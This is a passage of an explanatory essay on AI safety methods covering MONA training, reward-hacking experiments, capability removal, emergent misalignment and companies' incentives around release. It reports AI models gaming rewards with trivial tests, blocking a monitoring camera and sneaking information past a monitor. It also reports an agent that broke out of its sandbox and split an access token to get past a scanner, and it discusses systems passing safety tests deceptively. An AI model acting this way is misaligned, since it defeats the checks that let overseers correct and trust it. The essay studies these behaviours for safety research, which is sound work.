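*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on, with γ discounting the later ones. MONA drops all the later rewards, as if γ were 0, and adds a single new term:

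*r*₀ + *A*

*A* is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another AI system, and can spend as long on the forecast as the developer likes. But the forecast must not depend on what happened after the action.

Suppose an agent that trades electricity can spend $100 today in one of three ways, or keep it. Suppose also that ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) uses a discount factor, γ, of 1.

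| What the $100 pays for | Reward later | Overseer's forecast | Short-sighted training alone | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a battery | 300 | 250 | −100 | 200 | 150 |
| Tampering with the record of profits | 10,000 | 0 | −100 | 9,900 | −100 |
| A strange trade that turns out to be brilliant | 1,000 | 0 | −100 | 900 | −100 |

Ordinary RL favours the tampering, short-sighted training alone favours keeping the money, and MONA favours servicing the battery. MONA works here even if the overseer doesn't detect the tampering, as long as she sees no good reason to spend $100 on it. But MONA also discourages the brilliant trade, because she sees no good reason for that either.

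### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety claim as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. The researchers find these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A control incentive exists when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the thing it might control, to a reward that counts towards that action.

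Under ordinary RL, today's action affects the state of the world on later days, and today's reward and all later rewards count towards that action. The agent therefore has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, the action has the same effects on the world, but later rewards don't count towards it. The agent therefore has a control incentive over only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval.

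This is a clean result, but an agent could still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. The theorem also describes only what the training rewards, and the trained system may end up with different goals. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent could accidentally take the first step of a hack if that step looked good by itself, though they think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

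### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests that a correct solution should pass, and then wrote the solution. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness. The solution's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The setup was meant to resemble future work that is so hard to judge that people rely on the AI system to help define success. The researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was already good at such problems and would otherwise have had little room to improve.

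The researchers trained some copies of the model with ordinary RL and others with MONA. Both methods used the same scores, and the only difference was that ordinary RL also counted the solution's score towards the tests.

After about 500 training steps, ordinary RL had taught the model to cheat. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its solution returned the list unchanged, which passed every test. This was also eight characters shorter than sorting the list, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016 points. The MONA model sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary RL got higher training scores, but MONA's solutions did better on good tests that the model hadn't written.

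In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's inventors, Filan (2025) pointed out that MONA removes the reason to prefer easy tests, but ten trivial tests are still correct, so they should earn full marks under MONA too. Lindner answered that the grader probably favoured thorough tests a little, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. He thinks the grader's bias is realistic, since a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. That seems fair, but it means that the coding result depends partly on the grader's preference for thorough tests, as well as on the short horizon.

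The second experiment used a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent's job is to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box falling in. An agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera to block its view can get both boxes in. An honest solution that takes 8 moves would earn 0.92 points, while a dishonest one that takes 20 would earn 1.80.

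*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results from data that DeepMind released. Agents trained with ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. MONA agents never cheated and played as intended in 99.9%. In another test, the researchers applied MONA to an agent that already cheated every time, and the agent unlearned the hack. So MONA doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering the hack.

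The researchers also varied the horizon, which is the number of future moves that counted towards each action. With longer horizons, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took several boxes, the agent started to cheat only at a longer horizon. Outside a toy game, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so a developer would have to make a cautious guess about how long a horizon is safe.

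In a third experiment, on loan applications, ordinary RL taught a language model to sneak forbidden information past a monitor, and MONA did not.

### How good does the forecast have to be?

In the grid game, the approval came from a calculation of how well an honest player would do from each position. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to this approval. As the errors grew, agents with the shortest horizon solved the task less reliably. But even with large errors, agents did well without cheating at some longer horizon. Agents given no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, though they cheated less than agents given very inaccurate approval.

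So the forecast can be fairly poor. It matters more that it doesn't depend on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on outcomes instead. After the agent's first step, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and approval depended on how well the copy did. The agent soon learned to nudge the copy into using the forbidden information, and the cheating came back.

The overseer can base her approval on anything from a pure forecast to the observed outcome. The safest option is to ask whether the step would help if she had to finish the job herself, but then the agent can only learn plans that she could carry out. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, in which the overseer judges whether the step looks useful given that the agent will continue. She could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might notice a hack and correctly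 forecast a high reward without telling her why. At the other extreme, she bases her approval on the observed outcome, which turns MONA back into ordinary RL.

Filan generalised from cases like the prediction market, arguing that the danger comes from an overseer who can tell that a plan will be profitable but not how. Suppose an agent proposes a complicated company structure that would make money through fraud. An overseer who can't see that it would make money has no reason to approve it, and one who sees both the money and the fraud will reject it. The risk is that she sees the money but misses the fraud. Lindner agreed, but struggled to think of realistic cases in which someone could predict a plan's outcome so well while missing what is wrong with the plan.

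This middle position doesn't seem especially rare. Me-too investors, for instance, often judge correctly that a company will do well while knowing little about how it treats its suppliers.

 They copy other people's successful bets without asking where the profits come from, and a busy overseer could easily do the same.

### What short-sighted training gives up

The brilliant trade in the table resembles a famous move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no human overseer would have forecast its value.

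Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example counts less against MONA than it seems to. Sedol thought about the move when he saw it rather than dismissing it. Go programs have also found openings that made little sense to people at first, but that players could often understand by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts around 200. People can recognise many good ideas that they would never have had. Lindner says the same of research proposals, and expects that MONA could train a research assistant much better than he is.

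Some mathematical results support this hope. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible action, an agent that optimises MONA's objective perfectly will do at least as well as the expert. If the approval instead reflects how well a perfect player would do, the agent will play perfectly too. Real overseers meet neither condition, and the results don't quantify how much worse the agent does because of this.

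The experiments provide little evidence about this loss of performance, because the researchers designed the tasks so that ordinary RL would learn to game the reward, which favours MONA. Ordinary RL should perform better on a task like Go, where the score measures exactly what people want. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can mostly detect and fix those systems' hacks. They developed it for much more capable systems, but a company that waits for such systems before adopting MONA would be switching to an unfamiliar method when it had the most to lose from a drop in performance.

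Heath's own experiments hint at the difficulty. He replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with a simple program that had learned to tell honest play from cheating. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As he acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. These results are too weak to show whether an imperfect overseer makes MONA useless, unsafe or just slow to train.

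### Hacks and goals that remain

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a solution that just listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers relied on a length penalty to discourage this. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch than multi-step ones because there is less to check.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) suggests that reward hacking is still a serious problem. In its experiments, a chatbot was trained on single replies and on whole conversations, with a second model scoring the results. In both cases, the score kept rising while a separate measure of quality improved at first and then fell. The chatbot also learned some of the same tricks, such as packing several questions into one reply. The paper cites earlier findings that training on single replies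 makes a model neglect the conversation as a whole, which is a drawback of myopia when there is no good forecast to make up for it.

A model may already have picked up a long-term goal from human writing or other kinds of training before developers apply MONA to it. MONA would not reward the model for pursuing that goal over many steps, but it might not remove the goal either. Farquhar and colleagues mention that developers might give a model a lasting character, which then pursues hacks that its RL training never encouraged.

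Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has published arguments on both sides of this question. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) compares a model that wants reward for its own sake with one that seeks reward only as a means to some long-term goal. The second model needs extra reasoning about when to stop seeking reward. It never uses that reasoning in training, so training might gradually remove it. But *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that short-term motives may not last once the system is in use. One copy might adopt a long-term goal by chance, or because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and then pass the goal to other copies through shared memory. Both arguments are speculative, but the second is a reason to restrict what copies can pass to each other even if MONA works perfectly.

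### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

MONA is related to *process supervision*, in which developers reward the steps of a task as well as, or instead of, the result. In mathematics, for example, a grader might mark every line of a proof. Process supervision doesn't make a system short-sighted if later rewards still count towards earlier steps. In DeepMind's coding task, the model trained with ordinary RL cheated even though it also received a separate score for the tests.

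Step rewards can create new hacks. Suppose a grader gives 0.9 points to any line of a proof that looks sound. A good three-line proof earns 2.7 points, and the same proof with seven lines of padding earns 9. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that summing step rewards is a main cause of hacking, and that crediting each step with the lowest score from that step onward greatly reduces it. Padding then gains nothing. But the lowest score can belong to a later step, so an early step can still earn credit by making a later one easier to pass. This fix for padding therefore doesn't replace MONA.

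The survey also says that good step rewards are expensive because someone with expertise has to specify what a good step looks like, so developers look for cheaper ways to get them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists recent methods for training agents, including one that calculates a reward for each turn from the final outcome. This saves a lot of labour, but it brings the outcome back into the training signal, and MONA has to keep it out. A company could adopt step rewards for commercial reasons and get hardly any of the safety benefit.

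### Longer tasks

Customers want agents that can finish longer jobs, and METR's estimates suggest that agents are quickly getting better at them. An agent trained with MONA can still work for days while learning from one step at a time, but training it for long jobs takes more work. If a two-day job takes 2,000 actions, MONA needs 2,000 forecasts, while ordinary RL can use a single score at the end. Developers can group actions into bigger steps, but a bigger step leaves more room for a hack within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, which may be small for a very capable system.

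Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's report and later became MONA's senior author, isn't very worried about the horizons that developers use today. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2026, Shah thinks that developers run RL over periods of a week at most. He expects this to produce models that grab short-term reward, rather than models with the ambitious long-term goals that make power useful. His argument depends on current practice, which commercial pressure could change.

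OpenAI built a model to work by itself for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and some staff used it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes two of the failures that followed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post the results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment that was supposed to block outside access. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published the result. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

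In the other, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while its program ran. It wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

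OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One of the cases they missed was a command that would have killed every program the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before running. OpenAI then restored limited access and said it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

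### Was the long horizon to blame?

OpenAI blames the model's persistence, and longer working time alone could explain a lot. If each attempt to escape a sandbox has a 1% chance of success, a model that stops after five attempts will escape about 5% of the time, and one that makes 300 attempts will escape about 95% of the time. Neither model needs a goal beyond the task. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions as they worked for longer, a problem unrelated to long-term goals, and that training them to remember kept them compliant for longer.

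In both incidents the model was trying to finish its current task. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it sought access or information for use beyond that task. The incidents are therefore good evidence for limiting how long an agent runs unsupervised, but they provide only weak evidence about what happens when developers train a system to value long-term results.

They aren't a controlled test of running time either, because OpenAI compared the new model with earlier ones, which presumably differed in ability and training as well as persistence. A better test would give the same model ten minutes, a day and a week on the same tasks. A separate test would compare two models that differ only in how long after an action a reward could still reinforce it during training. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that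 reward hacking may get worse on longer tasks, where a model can exploit its reward through a series of actions, but leaves the question for future research.

MONA might have helped with the access token. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which an agent trained with ordinary RL against a scanner for malicious code learns to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, because the overseer would see no benefit in it. She would probably see no benefit in cutting a token in half either. The GitHub post is a harder case, because the contest's rules did ask for it. An overseer who had read those rules and forgotten the Slack instruction could have approved the submission.

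## Can dangerous capabilities be kept out of a system?

MONA is meant to remove an agent's reasons to misbehave, but a developer could instead limit what the agent is able to do. The OpenAI model that split an access token in two to get past a scanner relied on knowledge of tokens and scanners. A model without this knowledge would probably have got stuck.

### Why weaker systems might be safer

Carlsmith expects limits to help partly because people can more easily predict and correct a weaker system. A weaker system also has more reason to cooperate.

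Suppose an AI system can get 10 units of whatever it wants by cooperating. It could instead try to seize control of a company, which would get it 100 units if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Cooperating gets it more on average if its chance of success is below 10%. If the system has a 20% chance with good hacking skills and a 2% chance without them, removing those skills makes cooperation the better choice for it, even though its goals haven't changed.

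People rely on each other's limits in the same way. In Carlsmith's example, someone who hires a contractor pays him for the job, keeps him away from the company bank account and expects the law to discourage theft. These precautions work much less well if the contractor is a brilliant hacker.

Limits on a system have to exclude the right skills, because a single skill can be enough to make it dangerous. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that can only design viruses. The limits also have to last, and he notes that systems may pick up new skills in use and that companies have strong incentives to make their best systems more capable.

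### Not knowing and not telling

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Later training can teach it to refuse questions about weapons, but the knowledge stays in the model for users to extract.

Refusal has a more basic weakness as a safeguard against power-seeking, because it only restricts what the system tells users. A system with bad goals could refuse every question about hacking and still hack. Lacking the knowledge to hack would limit both the system and its users. *Position* (2026), a paper on capability control, argues for treating such limits as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment often depends on context and people's preferences, whereas capability control should set hard limits that hold even when someone tries to get round them.

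A model that answers questions on a forbidden subject badly may lack the knowledge, or may contain it without revealing it in its answers. Researchers usually check by retraining the model on that subject. If a little retraining brings back a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, the knowledge was probably there all along, since learning it from scratch would usually take much more training.

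### Leaving dangerous text out of training

The most direct method is to delete dangerous documents before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to compile a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then searched the training text for documents containing at least two of the terms. Their stricter filter deleted every match, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. In the last phase, a milder filter used a small classifier to restore harmless matches. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

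O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on filtered and unfiltered text, then tested them on dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, where guessing would score 25%, so they also used a harder version that scored each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading.

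The filtered models also withstood more retraining than earlier safeguards, which had typically failed within a few hundred steps. They still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant biology text, though that much retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find good training data harder to get than computing power. The biology data came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

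Deleting whole documents from training data is rather imprecise. A news story about a war may contain two sentences about a disease, and models can learn from such short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore hid individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

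The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Deleting whole documents instead gave a figure of about 1/30. The filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of its answers began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It was slightly worse at biology, which is close to medicine, but the researchers detected no loss in other sciences or the humanities. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as it did for a model treated with RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

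Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of a model's training data, then trained the model to refuse medical questions. It refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training, with no notable increase in refusals on other topics. They suggest that the model didn't need medical knowledge to recognise these questions, because it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Developers may therefore be able to combine data filtering with refusal training.

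### Putting knowledge where it can be deleted

Filtering works only if someone finds the dangerous text. Gradient routing instead trains on that text but confines what the model learns from it to a small part of the network, which developers can then delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested an early version on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Even after retraining on virology, the model's prediction error was 0.182 higher than normal on dangerous biology and 0.032 higher on general educational text.

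Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a later version, which they used to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia:

1. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, only the reserved part learned from it.
3. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to manage without it. The remaining articles could update the whole network.
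4. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

Training a dangerous capability into a reserved part of the model, then deleting that part, can work even when the labels are incomplete. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change that part most. In a test with English and Spanish stories, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of Spanish.

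The Wikipedia experiment also compared the methods directly, although on a model with only 254 million parameters. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 13 million tokens of biology text after RMU, 85 million after deleting the biology articles, and 92 million after gradient routing. Deleting medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well raised the figure for deletion to 92 million. Gradient routing slightly reduced the model's general knowledge, by as much as wasting 5% or 6% of the computing power used for training would have.

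Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once with GRAM, a method that gives each subject its own removable module. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million parameters. A company could switch each of the four modules on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A hospital could use the version with all four off as a scheduling assistant, which would have little knowledge of virology, while a vaccine laboratory could use the same model with the virology module on.

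GRAM removed the four subjects about as well as filtering did, and the model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one on everything else. The model also resisted retraining about as well as filtered models did, but this test used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used.

When the researchers labelled only half the training data, GRAM did much better than filtering. On the removed subjects, the GRAM model still predicted text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Much of what a small model learns from text on any subject is just how sentences work, so the 60% figure overstates how much the model still knew about the removed subjects.

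GRAM is mainly a defence against dangerous users. A version with the cybersecurity module switched on can hack, regardless of who benefits. If a company stores the complete network, an agent with access to the company's computers might find a way to switch the module on. Deleting the module from every copy would prevent this, but the company could then no longer sell the version with the module to trusted customers.

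### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is cheaper for a company that already has a trained model. Developers give the model a little extra training so that it does badly on the forbidden subject but as well as before on everything else. One method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of dangerous text.

Unlearning mostly seems to hide knowledge rather than remove it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites research in which retraining a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its dangerous abilities. Unlearning can also damage ordinary abilities. The survey describes models that learn to answer badly when they see words from the forbidden subject, so a harmless question that mentions a virus may get a poor answer.

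Newer unlearning methods are harder to reverse by retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports an experiment on removing dangerous biology knowledge from Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. After standard unlearning, retraining on 60 examples cut a measure of how much the model had forgotten from 0.74 to 0.37. With an added defence, the measure was still 0.64 after the same attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that older methods fail because they mainly change the most prominent features of the model's internal representations, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Changing less prominent features as well left a model with much less cybersecurity knowledge after an attack.

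Companies routinely retrain their models for harmless reasons, and this can accidentally restore hidden knowledge even if a misaligned system never gets the chance to retrain itself. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text, quickly stopped working. The models trained on filtered data gained no knowledge of such weapons.

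### Learning it again in use

A model that has never read about a subject can still look it up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology that were easy to answer with a particular scientific abstract and hard without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking helped by stopping models from using what they had just read, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and access to the abstracts together.

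O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for dangerous information doesn't gain much from having a model read it to her. This is reassuring about misuse, but a power-seeking agent would want the information for its own use. If it can browse the web, it might fill a gap in its training in only a few minutes.

Carlsmith thinks it's easier to keep a system from improving if its parameters stay fixed, but people will also want systems that remember and learn as they work. The LessWrong page *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* is about whether GRAM would still help once models can re-derive whatever they lack. *Position* lists a related open problem, that a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a skill nobody taught it.

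This probably matters more for some skills than for others. A good programmer who had never heard of a particular security flaw might find it by reading the code. Working out how to grow a dangerous virus would be much harder without a laboratory, because some of the necessary facts come only from experiments.

### Narrow training doesn't make a narrow system

Training a general model further on one job leaves its other abilities largely in place, so it is not a reliable way for a company to get a limited system more cheaply. The training can also change the model's behaviour far outside that job. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on tasks unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

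*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 using risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model also did worse on a test of honesty. Adjusting the model's internal activity in the direction of honesty reduced the share of misaligned answers only to 20–25%.

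Emergently misaligned models can misbehave in response to ordinary requests, whereas a model with weakened refusals gives a harmful answer when someone asks for one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the training material also affects the kind of misbehaviour. Training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice tends to produce models that make directly harmful recommendations.

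Researchers still disagree about why this happens. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is also uneven. They could partly predict a model's alignment scores on different questions from its internal activity before the narrow training. If these predictions become reliable, developers could use them to decide what to test.

These experiments show that training a model for a narrow task can have broad effects on its behaviour. They used deliberately bad training material, so they don't show that a model trained to fill in customs forms will seek power. But the possibility of broad effects is a problem for the version of Drexler's services in which each service is a general model with extra training, because a flaw in the training for one job could affect everything else the model can do.

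Filtering doesn't obviously solve this problem either. In earlier research, removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model doesn't need any particular fact to be rude. Wanting more power seems more like a tendency than a fact, so filtering may remove some of the means of seeking power without removing the inclination.

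### Which skills could a product do without?

The experiments mostly removed subjects that few customers would miss. In Roland and colleagues' main test, text on the four removable subjects came to 1% of the general text. The skills that would help an AI system gain power over people are much more widespread. The table below gives rough judgements about four of them.

| Skill | Where a model learns it | What the product loses without it |
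|---|---|---|
| Making pathogens more dangerous | A small number of scientific papers | Some medical and vaccine research |
| Breaking into computers | Security papers, but also ordinary code and manuals | Security testing and some debugging |
| Persuasion | Adverts, speeches, novels, emails | Sales, teaching, negotiation and much ordinary writing |
| Long-term planning | Almost any account of people doing things, and training on long tasks | Most of what makes it an agent |

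Pathogens are the most promising case. Programming knowledge is much harder to remove because it is useful for both writing software and attacking it. Removing Lisp shows that developers can isolate a rare programming language, but a model without Lisp can still write an attack in Python. Removing papers on cybersecurity should make a model worse at hacking, but it might not have stopped the model that cut up the access token, because beginners learn to split and rejoin text in the first week of a programming course.

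Persuasion and planning look even harder to keep out, because a tutor has to work out what will convince a student and a travel agent has to think several steps ahead. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also don't know how later training, such as on human feedback, would affect their modules. This matters a lot for agents, because they may learn much of their planning by practising tasks, which involves no dangerous document that could be deleted.

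A developer who removed everything useful for seeking power would probably not have a usable agent to sell. Removing a few skills could still reduce the risk. An agent that plans and programs well but knows no virology has one less way to threaten people. Facts about how a company monitors its own models may also be worth removing, since they are precise and appear in few documents. An agent that didn't know them would find it harder to avoid getting caught. The company would also have to keep those documents off any computer the agent could search.

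### What happens as models grow

Results from larger models are encouraging so far. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as both grew. Roland and colleagues saw the same pattern for filtering and GRAM in models with up to 5 billion parameters, although they ran the largest sizes only once, and the most advanced models are far larger. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also kept getting better at medicine as they grew, though much more slowly. A filtered model can therefore fall further behind an unfiltered one and still be more dangerous than its smaller predecessor.

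Carlsmith's objection about scaling mainly concerns the temptation to lift a cap as rivals pull ahead. Removing a single subject avoids much of this problem, because the model can keep improving at everything else. But the model may then get better at planning and programming, which are the hardest capabilities to remove, and its improvements may help it work out what its developers left out.

Companies have also been cautious about adopting these methods. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Anthropic, which helped develop GRAM, says it hasn't used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. A company that can sell a dangerous skill to trusted customers may prefer to restrict access to it instead of removing it,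 as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities.

Carlsmith hopes that limited systems will help find better safeguards, but how much they can help depends on which skills they lack. A model without knowledge of virology could probably do this work as well as any other. A model that couldn't program or plan would be much safer to use but much less helpful, because AI safety research consists largely of planning experiments and writing code.

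## Do developers have enough reason not to release a dangerous system?

A developer that can't remove a system's dangerous skills can still decide not to release it. Companies have strong selfish reasons to hold back a system that might seek power, and some sceptics think companies will therefore keep most such systems off the market.

### What a company stands to lose

The simplest reason not to release a dangerous system is that people don't buy products that misbehave, like the cat-killing robots in Carlsmith's example. He thinks even a reckless company will probably test a system extensively before release. He expects self-driving cars to be very safe by the time they are common. Companies may even make them too safe, since human drivers, who are worse, will keep crashing while the companies wait to release them.

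Companies that release a dangerous product can lose a great deal of money. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the model. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about $20 billion in direct costs, plus tens of billions more in cancelled orders (he misdates the crashes to 2017).

But Boeing had just as much reason to avoid a crash before it sold the first MAX. It was rushing to compete with a new Airbus, and its managers apparently thought the aircraft was safe enough. Even after the first crash, airlines kept flying the MAX for four months. A company that stands to lose billions is careful about dangers it recognises, but much less so about dangers it has missed or explained away.

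A large enough disaster would also threaten the people who released the system. Carlsmith points out that everyone who helps create a doomsday virus has a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory. Climate change is different, because most of the harm from a company's emissions falls on other people, years later. He still doesn't find this argument conclusive. People have often risked their lives for power, military victory or a scientific discovery, and do so more readily when they think the risk is small.

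### Systems that pass the tests

Carlsmith's main reply is that the argument doesn't depend on anyone releasing an obviously dangerous system. He worries about systems that are very useful and behave well in testing, but would seek power in some situation the tests didn't include.

Suppose companies develop 100 systems, ten of which would seek power after release. Eight of the ten misbehave during testing, so their makers scrap them. The companies release the other 92, including the two remaining dangerous systems. Commercial caution has prevented 80% of the dangerous releases, but it doesn't prevent the other two because their makers have seen nothing wrong with them.

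A system might pass safety tests only because it never had a good opportunity to misbehave, in which case passing doesn't show how it would act if it had one. A strategically aware system with long-term goals might also pass deliberately, behaving well until release because release would give it more influence. Carlsmith expects less sophisticated systems to try this clumsily first, but he notes that catching your children in a lie doesn't mean you could catch an adult much cleverer than you.

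A system's usefulness also makes it easier to set aside doubts about its safety. Carlsmith imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people and will work for food and entertainment. The chimps can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan election campaigns, but they would seize power if that got them more food. Even if everyone knew this, there would be enormous pressure in a pandemic to ask them for a vaccine, and a politician who refused their help might lose to one who accepted it.

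### A risk worth taking for the company

A company can also know about a risk and still find it worth taking, because other people would bear most of the loss. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion and carries a 1% chance of disaster. The company can lose at most $200 billion, so its expected loss is $2 billion, and on average it comes out $8 billion ahead. The disaster would cost society $10 trillion, so society's expected loss is $100 billion. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

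The table adds a company with ten times as much to lose. Its $2 trillion is roughly what Anthropic was worth when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The other numbers are invented.

| | Company with $200 billion to lose | Company with $2 trillion to lose | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
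| Loss in a disaster | $200 billion | $2 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 1% risk | $2 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Highest risk worth taking | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

At any risk between 0.1% and 5%, the smaller company gains from a release that makes society worse off. The larger company would refuse to release at 1%, so growth should make AI companies somewhat more careful. But the larger company would still accept up to five times as much risk as society should.

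Society may gain more from a release than the company earns, because customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it. If a release were worth $100 billion to everyone combined, society would break even at a 1% risk of a $10 trillion loss. So developers aren't necessarily too eager to release, but they have little reason to care whether society would lose $10 trillion or $100 trillion.

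Many real decisions are about how much testing to do. Suppose three more months of tests would halve the risk to 0.5% and cost the smaller company $2.5 billion in sales. The tests wouldn't be worth it for the company, because its expected loss would fall by only $1 billion, even though society's would fall by $50 billion.

Small risks also accumulate. If fifty releases each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. In practice the risks wouldn't be fully independent, because companies use similar training methods. In the extreme case, where all fifty systems share a single possible flaw, the chance of a disaster would be only 1%, but every system would fail together. Carlsmith adds that many limited failures could combine into a catastrophe that no single release caused. In that case, each company's product would have made little difference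 to the outcome.

### What changes when a rival is ready

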